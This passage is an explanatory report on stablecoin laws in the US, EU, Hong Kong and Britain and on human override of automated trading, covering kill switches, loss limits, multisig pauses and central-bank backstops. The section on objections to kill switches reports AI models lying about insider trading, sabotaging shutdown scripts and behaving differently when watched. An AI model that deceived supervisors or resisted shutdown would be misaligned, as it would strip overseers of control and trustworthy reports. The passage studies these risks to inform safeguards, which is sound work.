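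Other laws would still apply, including the ban on securities fraud, which TerraUSD's issuer broke. The U.S. Treasury's proposed rule, *GENIUS Act Regulations on Payment Stablecoin Issuance, Offer, and Sale* (2026), notes that the Act forbids marketing a product as a payment stablecoin unless it was issued under the Act. An issuer could perhaps avoid this ban by calling the coin something else.

A rival bill in the House of Representatives would have barred new coins backed by their issuer's own tokens for two years. Congress instead ordered the Treasury to study such coins, including their algorithms, reserves, governance and advertising. The report was due on July 18, 2026, but no published version is known.

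The Act defines these coins narrowly. The issuer must have promised a fixed amount of money for the coin, and the coin must rely "solely" on another token from the same issuer. Read literally, this fits TerraUSD poorly, because the swap paid out LUNA rather than money and a related foundation also held bitcoin. IRON, which was partly backed by USD Coin, would not fit at all. The study can still include both, since its scope extends to all stablecoins that are not payment stablecoins.

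### The power to freeze and burn

An approved issuer must be technically able to freeze, seize or burn (permanently destroy) its coins, and must do so when lawfully ordered to. For example, if a thief steals 10 million coins, a court could order the issuer to burn them and issue 10 million new ones to the owner. The U.S. Treasury's proposal would expressly allow this.

This power works better for theft and sanctions cases than for a run. The order must identify the coins or accounts with "reasonable particularity" and be open to review or appeal. During a run, thousands of holders are selling lawfully, so there may be no wrongdoer to name.

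Freezing can also come too late. A thief can exchange stolen coins for ether in a trading pool within seconds. The stolen coins then sit in the pool, and freezing them would hurt the people who supplied its tokens. If nobody can alter a coin's contract, nobody could carry out an order to freeze the coin unless its designers had built in that power.

### Europe's rules and the coins already trading

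The EU's Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation (MiCA) classifies stablecoins by what they are meant to track. A token meant to match the value of one official currency is an e-money token, even if an algorithm maintains its peg. Tokens meant to track something else, such as gold or several currencies, are asset-referenced tokens. MiCA would therefore cover a dollar-pegged coin like TerraUSD.

Under EU law, only a bank or a licensed e-money institution may issue an e-money token. The issuer must redeem the token in money at face value whenever a holder asks, and must keep the funds it receives in bank deposits and other safe assets. A purely algorithmic coin has no such funds, so nobody can lawfully offer it to the public in the EU.

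These rules have applied since June 30, 2024, but many coins from unauthorized issuers kept trading. In January 2025, the EU's markets regulator, ESMA, pressed exchanges to stop offering them and allowed a short period for customers to sell. At the end of March, Binance ended ordinary trading for European customers in several coins, including Tether, Dai and what remained of TerraUSD. Customers could keep the coins they owned.

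In the same month, Germany's regulator, BaFin, stopped Ethena's German subsidiary from issuing USDe, citing problems with reserves and capital. Ethena agreed to wind down the subsidiary, but USDe continued to trade elsewhere because an Ethena company outside the EU also issued it.

MiCA gives every holder, not only large customers, a right to redeem. This should keep prices closer to the peg but, if Ma, Zeng and Zhang are right, could also make runs more likely. MiCA's recovery plans can include fees on redemptions, daily limits or a suspension to slow a run.

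### Hong Kong and Britain

Hong Kong's Stablecoins Ordinance, in force since August 2025, requires issuers to hold full reserves and normally to pay redemptions within one business day. It also reaches further abroad than most such laws, because anyone who issues a coin pegged to the Hong Kong dollar needs a license, wherever they are based.

Britain's crypto regime is due to start in October 2027. Its stablecoin category covers coins that hold their value through reserves, so a purely algorithmic coin would count as an ordinary crypto token.

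The Bank of England has separate plans for systemic stablecoins, which people use so widely for payments that a failure could threaten financial stability. In November 2025, it proposed that their issuers keep at least 40% of reserves in deposits at the Bank itself and the rest in short-term British government debt. Deposits at the Bank would avoid the problem USD Coin had when Silicon Valley Bank failed, because a central bank cannot run out of its own currency. The Bank was also considering lending to issuers in a crisis.

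| Place | Start of the rules | Treatment of a coin like TerraUSD |
|---|---|---|
| United States | January 2027 | Probably outside the definition, and not banned |
| European Union | June 2024 | Inside the definition, but unable to comply |
| Hong Kong | August 2025 | Inside the definition, but unable to comply |
| Britain | October 2027 | Outside the stablecoin category, and treated as an ordinary crypto token |

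### Attestations, audits and code reviews

Issuers often describe three different checks as "audits". In a reserve attestation, an accountant checks the issuer's statement of its coins and reserves, usually for a single date. A financial audit covers the whole company's accounts for a year, including its debts and its dealings with related companies. In a code review, programmers search the smart contracts for mistakes.

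The GENIUS Act requires stablecoin issuers to publish a monthly report on the number of coins outstanding and the amount, type, average maturity and location of their reserves. An accounting firm must examine each report, and the issuer's chief executive and chief financial officer must certify it. Knowingly certifying a false report is a crime.

A company can prepare for a check on a known date. In 2021, New York's attorney general found that Tether had received about $382 million from Bitfinex, an exchange related to it, on the day in 2017 when accountants verified its reserves. Monthly checks make this harder, but a company could still borrow money at the end of each month. An audit is more likely to reveal such a loan.

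Approved issuers must have annual audits only if they have more than $50 billion of coins outstanding and do not already file reports with the SEC. This requirement may not apply to any issuer at first. All stablecoins other than Tether and USD Coin were together worth only about $32 billion in April 2026. Circle, which issues USD Coin, is a listed company that already publishes audited accounts. Tether is based in El Salvador, and the requirement does not cover foreign issuers.

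The Act leaves technology standards to regulators and does not itself require a code review. The MIT Digital Currency Initiative's *The GENIUS Act is Now Law. What's Missing?* warns that a coin could comply with the law and still be technically inadequate. Suppose an issuer holds $10 billion of reserves for 10 billion coins, and a bug lets an attacker create another billion. Each coin is then backed by only 91 cents, even though the last attestation was correct. The Initiative adds that it is unclear who would be responsible for such a failure, or whether holders could still enforce redemption.

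The failures described earlier would have required different checks.

| Failure | Most useful check | What it could have exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Dai, 2020 | Code review that simulated congestion | Auctions that a bid of zero could win |
| TerraUSD, 2021 | Financial audit | LUNA released to a trading firm far below the market price |
| IRON, 2021 | Code review | The delayed price feed and the failure of redemptions when TITAN was nearly worthless |
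| TerraUSD, 2022 | Financial audit | The cost of subsidizing depositors' interest |
| USD Coin, 2023 | Attestation, in part | The amount in bank deposits, but not that a bank was about to fail |
| USDe, 2025 | Review of the exchange's pricing rules | Collateral valued at one exchange's own price |
| deUSD, 2025 | Attestation | Heavy lending of reserves to one borrower |

Any of these checks could have failed. The 2021 rescue of TerraUSD rested on a verbal agreement, which an auditor could have missed. In May 2022, TerraUSD's swap worked roughly as its public code specified, so a reviewer looking for programming errors could have approved it. Finding the weakness required an economic test of what would happen if every holder tried to cash out.

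### New ties to banks and government debt

Full reserves remove the main weakness of algorithmic coins but make stablecoins depend on banks and government debt. American deposit insurance normally covers $250,000 per customer at each bank. Circle's deposits at Silicon Valley Bank were about 13,000 times that limit.

The RealClearMarkets opinion piece *Will Payment Stablecoins Benefit From Federal Deposit Insurance?* (2025) argues that the deposit insurance fund has already bailed out stablecoins. The Act excludes failed issuers that aren't bank subsidiaries from this insurance, but the government may still rescue the banks that hold their money. Issuers could come to expect such rescues and choose banks less carefully. The Act requires regulators to write rules on how much money an issuer may keep at any one bank, which should reduce this risk.

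MiCA strengthens the link between stablecoins and banks by requiring issuers of e-money tokens to keep at least 30% of their funds in bank deposits. Deposits help issuers meet redemptions quickly, but a run on a large coin would also drain deposits from the issuer's banks.

Short-term government debt is safer than a large bank deposit, but issuers may have to sell it quickly. Brookings' *Stablecoins after GENIUS* estimates the market at about $270 billion in June 2026, somewhat below the April estimate given earlier. If all the reserves were in government debt maturing evenly over 93 days, about 1% would mature each day. Issuers would then need more than nine days to pay out a tenth of the coins, or $27 billion, without selling any debt. Holders can sell their coins at any hour, including on weekends, when the market for government debt is closed.

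In *Stablecoins After GENIUS*, Liang and Neiman (2026) expect issuers' growing demand for federal debt to lower the government's borrowing costs. They also expect it to shorten the debt's average maturity, which would make interest costs more variable, and warn that small businesses could find it harder to borrow.

The bankruptcy rules for issuers give coin holders another reason to run. Holders have first claim on the reserves, but redemptions stop when the issuer enters bankruptcy. The court must try to order the first payments within 14 days of a required hearing. Someone who redeems a day before the bankruptcy gets cash immediately, while someone who waits could go weeks without it, even if the reserves fully cover the coins.

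### Offshore and decentralized coins

American restrictions on foreign stablecoins take effect in two stages. From January 2027, exchanges may offer a foreign payment stablecoin only if its issuer can and will obey lawful orders. From July 18, 2028, the issuer must also have American approval or meet the conditions for foreign issuers. These include a comparable law in its home country, registration with the OCC and enough reserves in the United States to meet American customers' demands.

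The restrictions apply to businesses such as exchanges and custodians. Congress exempted direct transfers between individuals and excluded blockchain software and trading pools from its definition of a service provider. An American could therefore still get an unapproved coin from a pool like Uniswap's.

Decentralized coins also remain largely outside the rules. Ledger Insights' *GENIUS Act* explains that the law's redemption wording seems intended to leave out coins such as USDe and USDS, the successor to Dai, because their issuers do not promise to pay money. But the same wording could create a loophole. Someone could lock an unlawful foreign coin in a smart contract and issue a "wrapped" token that holders can exchange only for the locked coin. Because holders would receive another token rather than money, the wrapped token might not count as a payment stablecoin. The U.S. Treasury has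 asked for comments on when creating a wrapped token should count as issuing a new stablecoin.

MiCA has a similar gap for coins with no identifiable issuer. Regulators can still restrict the exchanges that list them, but not trades between people who use only blockchain software.

### Should the law allow algorithmic coins?

A reserve-backed coin depends on a company, its banks and a government, any of which can fail or freeze an account. People who distrust all three have a legitimate reason to want an alternative. It may also seem inconsistent to let people buy LUNA, which could lose all its value, but not a coin backed by it. A ban in one country may only move the issuer to one with weaker supervision.

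The first argument supports stablecoins backed by crypto collateral better than purely algorithmic ones. Collateralized coins have failed in other ways, but they offer much of the same independence without relying on their own popularity.

A promise of stability changes what people do with their money, which the comparison with LUNA leaves out. Many people used TerraUSD like a savings account, and the smallest depositors lost the largest share of their money. The mechanism was public in its code, but that was not enough to protect them. But investors also believed a false account of the 2021 recovery, so TerraUSD is not a fair test of whether honest warnings would work.

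The argument about moving abroad is partly right, since USDe still trades. But keeping a coin off large exchanges makes it harder to sell to ordinary savers and limits its growth, and a smaller coin does less damage when it fails. A law could allow algorithmic coins as experiments while capping their size or barring their use as collateral. The GENIUS Act doesn't cap their size, and although it restricts the use of unapproved payment stablecoins as collateral at brokers and clearing houses, that rule also doesn't cover a coin that pays in tokens.

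## Whether people can override automated markets in time

Laws can require firms to have a kill switch, but someone with the authority to use it still has to notice the problem and act before most of the damage is done. Staff have eventually managed this when one firm's program malfunctioned. A crash involving many firms' programs is harder to stop, because it can be over in minutes and nobody controls all of them.

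### What people can do that programs cannot

A program can follow its instructions and still do the wrong thing. Citigroup's selling algorithm worked as designed in 2022, but only the trader knew how large the order should have been. People can also improvise when there is no rule to follow, as there was none for a stablecoin run caused by a bank failure. US officials decided over a weekend to protect all of Silicon Valley Bank's depositors, which steadied USD Coin.

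Override also supports accountability, because it would be hard to hold managers responsible for a model they could not stop. Jonathan Hall, an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee and a former trader, argues in *Monsters in the deep?* (2024) that a manager who chooses a complex trading model over a simpler one is responsible for any harm the difference causes. Regulators also need a person to hold responsible because, as Danielsson points out, an AI does not care about going to jail or losing a bonus.

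But people who can stop a program do not necessarily know when they should. Hall describes a 2014 experiment in which researchers changed a picture of a panda so slightly that people could not see any difference, yet a neural network identified the animal as a gibbon with very high confidence. A tiny change in prices might similarly switch a trading model from "buy" to "strong sell". Anyone can see that the picture still shows a panda, but a supervisor looking at the trading signal would find it extremely hard to tell whether the model had made a mistake or found something real in the prices.

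### What each second of delay costs

If a faulty program loses money at a steady rate *r*, the loss by the time someone stops it is

loss = *r* · (*t*<sub>detect</sub> + *t*<sub>decide</sub> + *t*<sub>act</sub>)

Citigroup took about ten of the 14 minutes to detect the problem and most of the rest to cancel the order, so a better alert would have saved more time than a faster kill switch.

Suppose an agent loses $10,000 a second. A person needs two minutes to notice, one minute to decide and 20 seconds to cancel the agent's orders. A preset limit stops the agent once it has lost $100,000, which takes 10 seconds. The exchange pauses trading in the stock for five minutes if the price moves too far, which in this example happens after 105 seconds.

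| Control | Time until the agent stops trading | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| A person alone | 200 seconds | $2 million |
| An exchange pause, then a person | 105 seconds | $1.05 million |
| A preset loss limit | 10 seconds | $0.1 million |

The pause gives the person time to finish investigating and cancel the orders. If nobody cancels them within five minutes, the agent starts trading again. The pause would never begin if the agent spread its trades over many stocks and moved each price only slightly. The preset limit is by far the fastest control, but it covers only what its designers chose to measure. For example, an agent that sells early in a crash may lose very little while making the crash worse for everyone else.

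Delay costs more when losses accelerate, as they can in a selling spiral. If the rate of loss starts at *r* per second and doubles every minute, the total after *T* seconds is

loss = *r* · (60 / ln 2) · (2^(*T*/60) − 1)

If losses start at $10,000 a second, a person who takes 200 seconds to respond loses $7.9 million. A person who takes 100 seconds loses $1.9 million, so halving the response time prevents about three quarters of the loss.

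One way to save time is to stop the program first and investigate afterward. Suppose an investigation takes *t* seconds and a needless stop costs *C*. If *p* is the probability that the alarm is real, stopping first is cheaper on average when

*p* > *C* / (*C* + *rt*)

If a malfunctioning trading program loses $10,000 a second, investigating the alarm for one minute before stopping the program costs the firm $600,000. If a needless stop costs the firm $50,000, it should stop the program before investigating whenever the alarm has more than about an 8% chance of being real. But if the program is a market maker and its absence costs other investors $2 million, including that cost raises the threshold to 77%. A firm that counts only its own costs will therefore stop its market-making program more readily than is good for the market.

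### Breeden's case for market-wide guardrails

Danielsson distinguishes three levels of human involvement. A human in the loop makes every decision with the AI's help, a human on the loop supervises a running system and can intervene, and with the human out of the loop, the AI acts alone. He says much of finance is at the first level but moving toward the second. He considers firms' promises always to keep a human in the loop "usually not credible", because they will not last if automation saves enough money.

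In June 2026, the Bank of England's Sarah Breeden similarly called it "unlikely to be realistic" to rely on a human in the loop for all agent actions (Breeden 2026, *Agents of change*). The agents in Wang and Saxena's simulation made a decision every four minutes, or about 97 in a US trading day. A reviewer who spent one minute on each decision and took no breaks could supervise at most four agents, so 400 agents would need 100 reviewers. Reviewing small payments is even less practical, because ten seconds of attention from someone earning $20 an hour costs about 5.6 cents, nearly a fifth of the 29-cent average payment on the x402 network.

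Breeden wants central banks to ask whether the financial system as a whole can observe and contain what AI models do. Project Logos could examine whether agents' goals can include public policy objectives. It could also examine whether markets need new guardrails, modeled on today's circuit breakers and kill switches, to restrict or halt all trading when malfunctioning AI causes a crash. She raises these guardrails as a research question and does not commit the Bank to them. Even so, Seers (2026) says the speech follows years in which the Bank insisted that existing frameworks were sufficient.

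A switch that stopped only AI agents would require exchanges to know which orders came from agents. Business Quarter reports that firms will need to establish which system started a transaction, whom it represented and what authority it had. Without such records, an exchange could still cut off a whole firm or halt the whole market, as it already can.

It would also be hard to decide when to use the switch. According to Business Quarter, the Financial Policy Committee warned in November that autonomous systems could speed up movements of deposits and investments even if each system worked as intended. A rule that allowed the switch only after someone identified a faulty model could therefore leave it unused in the kind of crash that worries the committee.

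Getting authority to act also takes time. In October 2025, Hall told a parliamentary committee that the Bank of England would tend to raise concerns with the firms involved before speaking to regulators (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). That order makes sense for a risk that builds over months, but in a crash lasting minutes, someone would need advance permission to act alone. They would also need counterparts abroad, since a British official cannot halt trading in New York.

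### Hall's two imaginary traders

In a 2024 speech, Hall imagines two trading programs built on neural networks. "Val" estimates what assets are worth and buys those that look cheap and sells those that look expensive. "Flo" predicts what other traders will do. Val might trade erratically or fail to adapt when the market changes. Flo might learn that it earns the most in unstable markets and start amplifying shocks.

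Hall wants trading algorithms to have internal stop limits and human oversight that includes a kill switch. These controls suit Val better than Flo, because Val's mistakes would probably show up as losses. Flo could make money while making a crash worse. A loss limit would not stop it then, and its manager might see no reason to.

For programs like Flo, Hall relies more on training and testing. Firms would train the program to follow the regulatory rule book and keep reinforcing those rules, because neural networks can forget what they have learned. Testers would create difficult scenarios to see how the program reacts to shocks, and check whether it values compliance or merely avoids getting caught. In the Academy of Social Sciences' *Exploring the impact of AI in the financial sector*, Hall calls financial markets an obvious testing ground for AI alignment, partly because they already have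 rules for human traders.

Training and testing happen before a crash, so they avoid the problem of reaction time. But a model may act differently in a test. Breeden cites evidence that some models do, and 信報財經新聞's *AI丨英央行官員:智能體興起或引發市場崩盤* (2026) reports that she compared AI models to teenagers who lie about what they have done and change their behavior when someone is watching.

The type of stop limit also matters, because a limit that blocks new orders is safer for the market than one that sells everything. Hall warns that firms with similar stop-loss practices can end up selling at the same time, and in Wang and Saxena's simulation, stop-losses caused a far deeper crash than the one they were meant to contain. Hall also thinks the common arrangement in which simpler algorithms act on AI's predictions may be less dangerous.

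Hall returned to the subject on November 11, 2026, in the speech *Principals and Agents*. *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026) reports his warning that autonomous agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity. The last risk complicates the use of kill switches, because stopping the agents could also reduce liquidity.

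### Which objections to kill switches have evidence

Danielsson argues that AI systems "cannot simply be turned off" because markets may depend on them, several firms' systems may interact, and an AI may anticipate a shutdown and adapt. His slides cite no evidence for these claims, but events and experiments provide some.

The objection about dependence has the best support, at least for programs that supply liquidity. When market makers' programs stopped during the 2010 Flash Crash, some sellers were left with one-cent bids. A few bidders won ether for nothing in Dai's auctions in March 2020 because liquidation bots were absent. None of these programs is known to have used AI, but the harm came from their absence, so the same would apply to AI market makers.

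In the earlier example of the feedback formula, a 1% shock led to a total fall of 2% with all market makers present and 6% after they had withdrawn 40% of their depth. An official who halted AI market makers that supplied 40% of the depth could therefore triple the fall. Halting programs that were selling into the fall would reduce it. A market-wide switch that cancelled every agent's orders would remove both the depth and the selling, so its net effect would be unpredictable.

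Shutting down one firm's systems can also remove liquidity that other firms provide. Jackson explains in *Frenemies at the gates* that many principal trading firms, which often act as market makers, use banks' systems to carry out and settle some of their trades. They also rely on banks for financing and access to clearing houses. If a bank switched off its trading systems to contain a faulty agent, it could cut off market makers whose programs were working properly.

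The market's dependence on automated trading is a much weaker objection to shutting down a single program that is plainly malfunctioning. Knight Capital and Citigroup both ended their errors by stopping the orders, and neither shutdown is known to have harmed the market.

There is also good evidence that systems at different firms interact. In the Flash Crash, one fund's selling program set its pace by trading volume, which other firms' programs had inflated. In March 2023, fixed one-for-one swaps spread the fall in USD Coin to stablecoins that had no money at Silicon Valley Bank. A kill switch at one firm cannot stop such a chain reaction, and other programs may react to the firm's cancelled orders as they would to bad news. Firm-level switches can still be useful, but these interactions are a good reason to test what happens when several firms use them together.

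The evidence that AI would evade a shutdown comes only from laboratories, and no trading agent is known to have done so in a real market. Danielsson cites a 2024 experiment by Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn in which researchers told an AI to comply with securities laws and maximize profits. It traded on inside information and lied about it. This shows that a model can hide misconduct from its supervisors, which would delay detection. More direct evidence comes from the nonprofit Palisade Research, which found in 2025 that some language models sabotaged a shutdown script to finish their tasks, in some runs even after being told to allow the shutdown.

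A firm can make sabotage much harder by putting the switch out of the agent's reach. A broker or exchange can reject orders without the agent's cooperation, whereas a written instruction to stop works only if the model obeys it. An agent could still prepare for a market-wide halt by selling early, which would strengthen the magnet effect. This is more plausible than sabotage because it requires neither deception nor access to the switch.

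### Who can pause a stablecoin

A protocol pause works through a smart contract that stores a list of authorized accounts. When those accounts send the instruction to pause, the contract refuses certain requests until someone lifts the pause. Sometimes a company holds the keys to these accounts, as Circle does for pausing USD Coin transfers. Other systems divide the keys among several people and require a minimum number of signatures.

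The number of signatures involves a trade-off between speed and security. Suppose nine people hold one key each. In an emergency at night, each has a 60% chance of responding within ten minutes. Over a year, each key has a 5% chance of being stolen. If these chances are independent, the results are:

| Signatures required | Chance of a pause within ten minutes | Chance that thieves obtain enough keys in a year |
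|---|---|---|
| 1 of 9 | Over 99.9% | 37% |
| 3 of 9 | 97% | 0.8% |
| 5 of 9 | 73% | 0.003% |
| 7 of 9 | 23% | Almost zero |

The last column is too optimistic if one company holds several keys or all the keyholders use the same software. In March 2022, thieves took roughly $600 million from the Ronin network, which connected a video game to Ethereum, after gaining control of five of its nine keys, including four held by a single company.

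The keyholders' powers matter as much as the number of keyholders who must agree. If they can only pause a contract, a thief with their keys can disrupt it but not empty it. The lending program Compound, for example, let its emergency keyholder pause new loans and liquidations, but not prevent users from withdrawing their money or repaying their debts, and only a vote could lift the pause.

Emergency powers can be too narrow to stop a failure. In September 2021, a faulty update made Compound pay some users far too many of its own tokens, putting about $80 million at risk. Compound's emergency power did not cover these payments, and correcting the error required about a week of voting and waiting.

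Pausing the wrong function can also make a run worse. If a pause stops redemptions, holders can still sell the coin on exchanges, as they did with USD Coin, and the price may fall further. If it stops liquidations, collateral can lose value before anyone can sell it. For example, if ether falls by more than a third, collateral that was worth $150 no longer fully covers a loan of 100 Dai. The pause then only shifts the loss from the borrower to the holders of the coin.

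An emergency shutdown closes the whole system and distributes its assets. In MakerDAO's original design for Dai, holders of the voting token MKR could trigger a shutdown by giving up 50,000 tokens, about 5% of the supply. The system destroyed those tokens, which discouraged careless use. It then fixed the prices of the collateral. Borrowers could take back any collateral beyond their debt, and after a waiting period, Dai holders could exchange each Dai for a dollar's worth of collateral at the fixed prices. MakerDAO used a planned shutdown to retire an older version of Dai in May 2020.

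A shutdown protects a holder's claim but ends the peg. If ether costs $2,000 when the system fixes its price, each Dai becomes a claim on 0.0005 ether. If ether falls by 20% before the holder can sell, the holder gets 80 cents per Dai.

A purely algorithmic coin has little to distribute to its holders if it closes. Terra's defenders spent roughly $2.5 billion trying to save it. If Terra had closed before the run and divided that sum equally among its 18.5 billion coins, holders would have received about 14 cents per coin. This would have treated small depositors more fairly than the run did, but the payout would still have been a disaster for most of them. Terra halted its chain only after LUNA had lost almost all its value.

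### Beanstalk and the cost of an emergency power

An emergency power can itself cause losses. Beanstalk, an algorithmic stablecoin system, relied on credit from its users instead of a backing token. Users who deposited tokens could vote on changes. Ordinary proposals took about a week, but an emergency route let a two-thirds majority carry out a proposal after a day.

In April 2022, an attacker borrowed enough money to briefly hold a two-thirds majority of the votes in Beanstalk, a stablecoin system, and used its emergency route to approve a proposal that handed over the system's funds. Beanstalk and its users lost about $182 million, of which the attacker kept roughly $80 million, and the stablecoin lost most of its value. The emergency route worked as written, but its designers had assumed that anyone with two thirds of the votes would have a lasting interest in the system.

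Anyone could have read the proposal during the one-day wait, but nobody stopped it. A longer wait would have given users more time to recognize the danger, but in March 2023, MakerDAO's 48-hour delay held up a sensible response to the run on USD Coin until the worst was over. No single waiting period suits both cases. A better solution is to let a few people pause a system quickly but require a long wait before anyone can change its code or move its money. Counting only votes that people held before a proposal appeared would also prevent someone from winning a vote with a momentary loan.

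Beanstalk's team paused the system after the theft. When it reopened in August 2022, a group of keyholders had taken over the power to carry out changes. This made the same attack impossible but required users to trust the keyholders.

### Limits, slowdowns and spare systems

Preset limits are the best protection against errors that firms can describe in advance, such as an order above a certain value. They work even if no one is awake or recognizes the problem. They can fail when their thresholds are outdated, as Citigroup's were, or when the danger is one that nobody thought to measure.

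A staged slowdown can give people more time without removing all of a program's liquidity at once. Suppose the agent that loses $10,000 a second must cut its trading to a tenth after losing $100,000. It reaches that point after ten seconds and then loses $1,000 a second. If a person takes 200 seconds to stop it, the total loss is $290,000 instead of $2 million. False alarms also do less harm, because a healthy market maker can keep offering small trades while staff investigate. But a slowdown helps only when new trades cause the losses. It will not reduce the loss on a large position the agent already holds while the price is falling.

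Fallback systems address the problem of dependence. Discussing cyberattacks, Breeden asks whether key firms should have completely separate backup systems or be able to rebuild core systems quickly from scratch. She also raises the possibility of one institution taking over another's basic functions, as in the "Power Banking" program that Ukraine launched in 2022. Similarly, a trading firm that switched off its AI market maker could replace it with a rule-based algorithm that offered smaller trades at a wider spread.

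Such a fallback needs regular testing under realistic conditions. Knight Capital's staff returned to an older version of their software during the emergency and spread the fault to every server. People also need practice to take over from machines. Danielsson warns that automation can eliminate junior jobs in risk management and operations, which would gradually weaken a firm's ability to oversee its systems. A firm could then have a kill switch and a manual procedure but no staff who know how to trade without the AI.

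### Central-bank support

A central bank can stop a selling spiral by lending to firms or buying assets, without switching off any trading program. Hall describes the Bank of England's market intervention in autumn 2022 as part of its efforts to counter forces that amplify shocks. A government budget announcement on September 23 had caused British government bond prices to fall sharply, and funds that managed pension money with borrowed cash had to sell. The Bank announced on September 28 that it would buy bonds, and it had bought £19.3 billion by mid-October. Its five-day response was fast enough then but would be far too slow for a crash that lasts minutes.

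Danielsson proposes central-bank facilities that start automatically under published rules. Central banks usually prefer to decide case by case and leave traders unsure what they will do. He argues that a credible trigger could prevent some runs from starting, because AI systems would have no reason to coordinate on strategies that pay only if prices fall below the trigger.

Suppose a bond costs $100 and an AI trader expects a run to push it to $80. The trader can sell at $97, buy the bond back at $80 and make $17. If the central bank has promised to buy unlimited amounts at $90, the most the trader can make is $7, and investors who keep the bond know they cannot lose more than $10. But the promise must be large enough. If the central bank will buy only $10 billion of the $100 billion of bonds that investors hold, they have a reason to rush to sell before the money runs out.

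The promise also encourages borrowing. A lender who knows the bond cannot fall more than 10% can safely lend traders up to nine times their own money. The central bank then bears a risk that the traders and their lenders should bear, so traders will build larger positions. Danielsson accepts that a poorly designed facility would create this moral hazard. Hall (2025), in *Financial Stability And Growth*, describes the choice as a balance between private-sector resilience and public support. Leverage limits could reduce the danger, but regulators would have to impose them before a crisis, when traders are making money and the limits look unnecessary.
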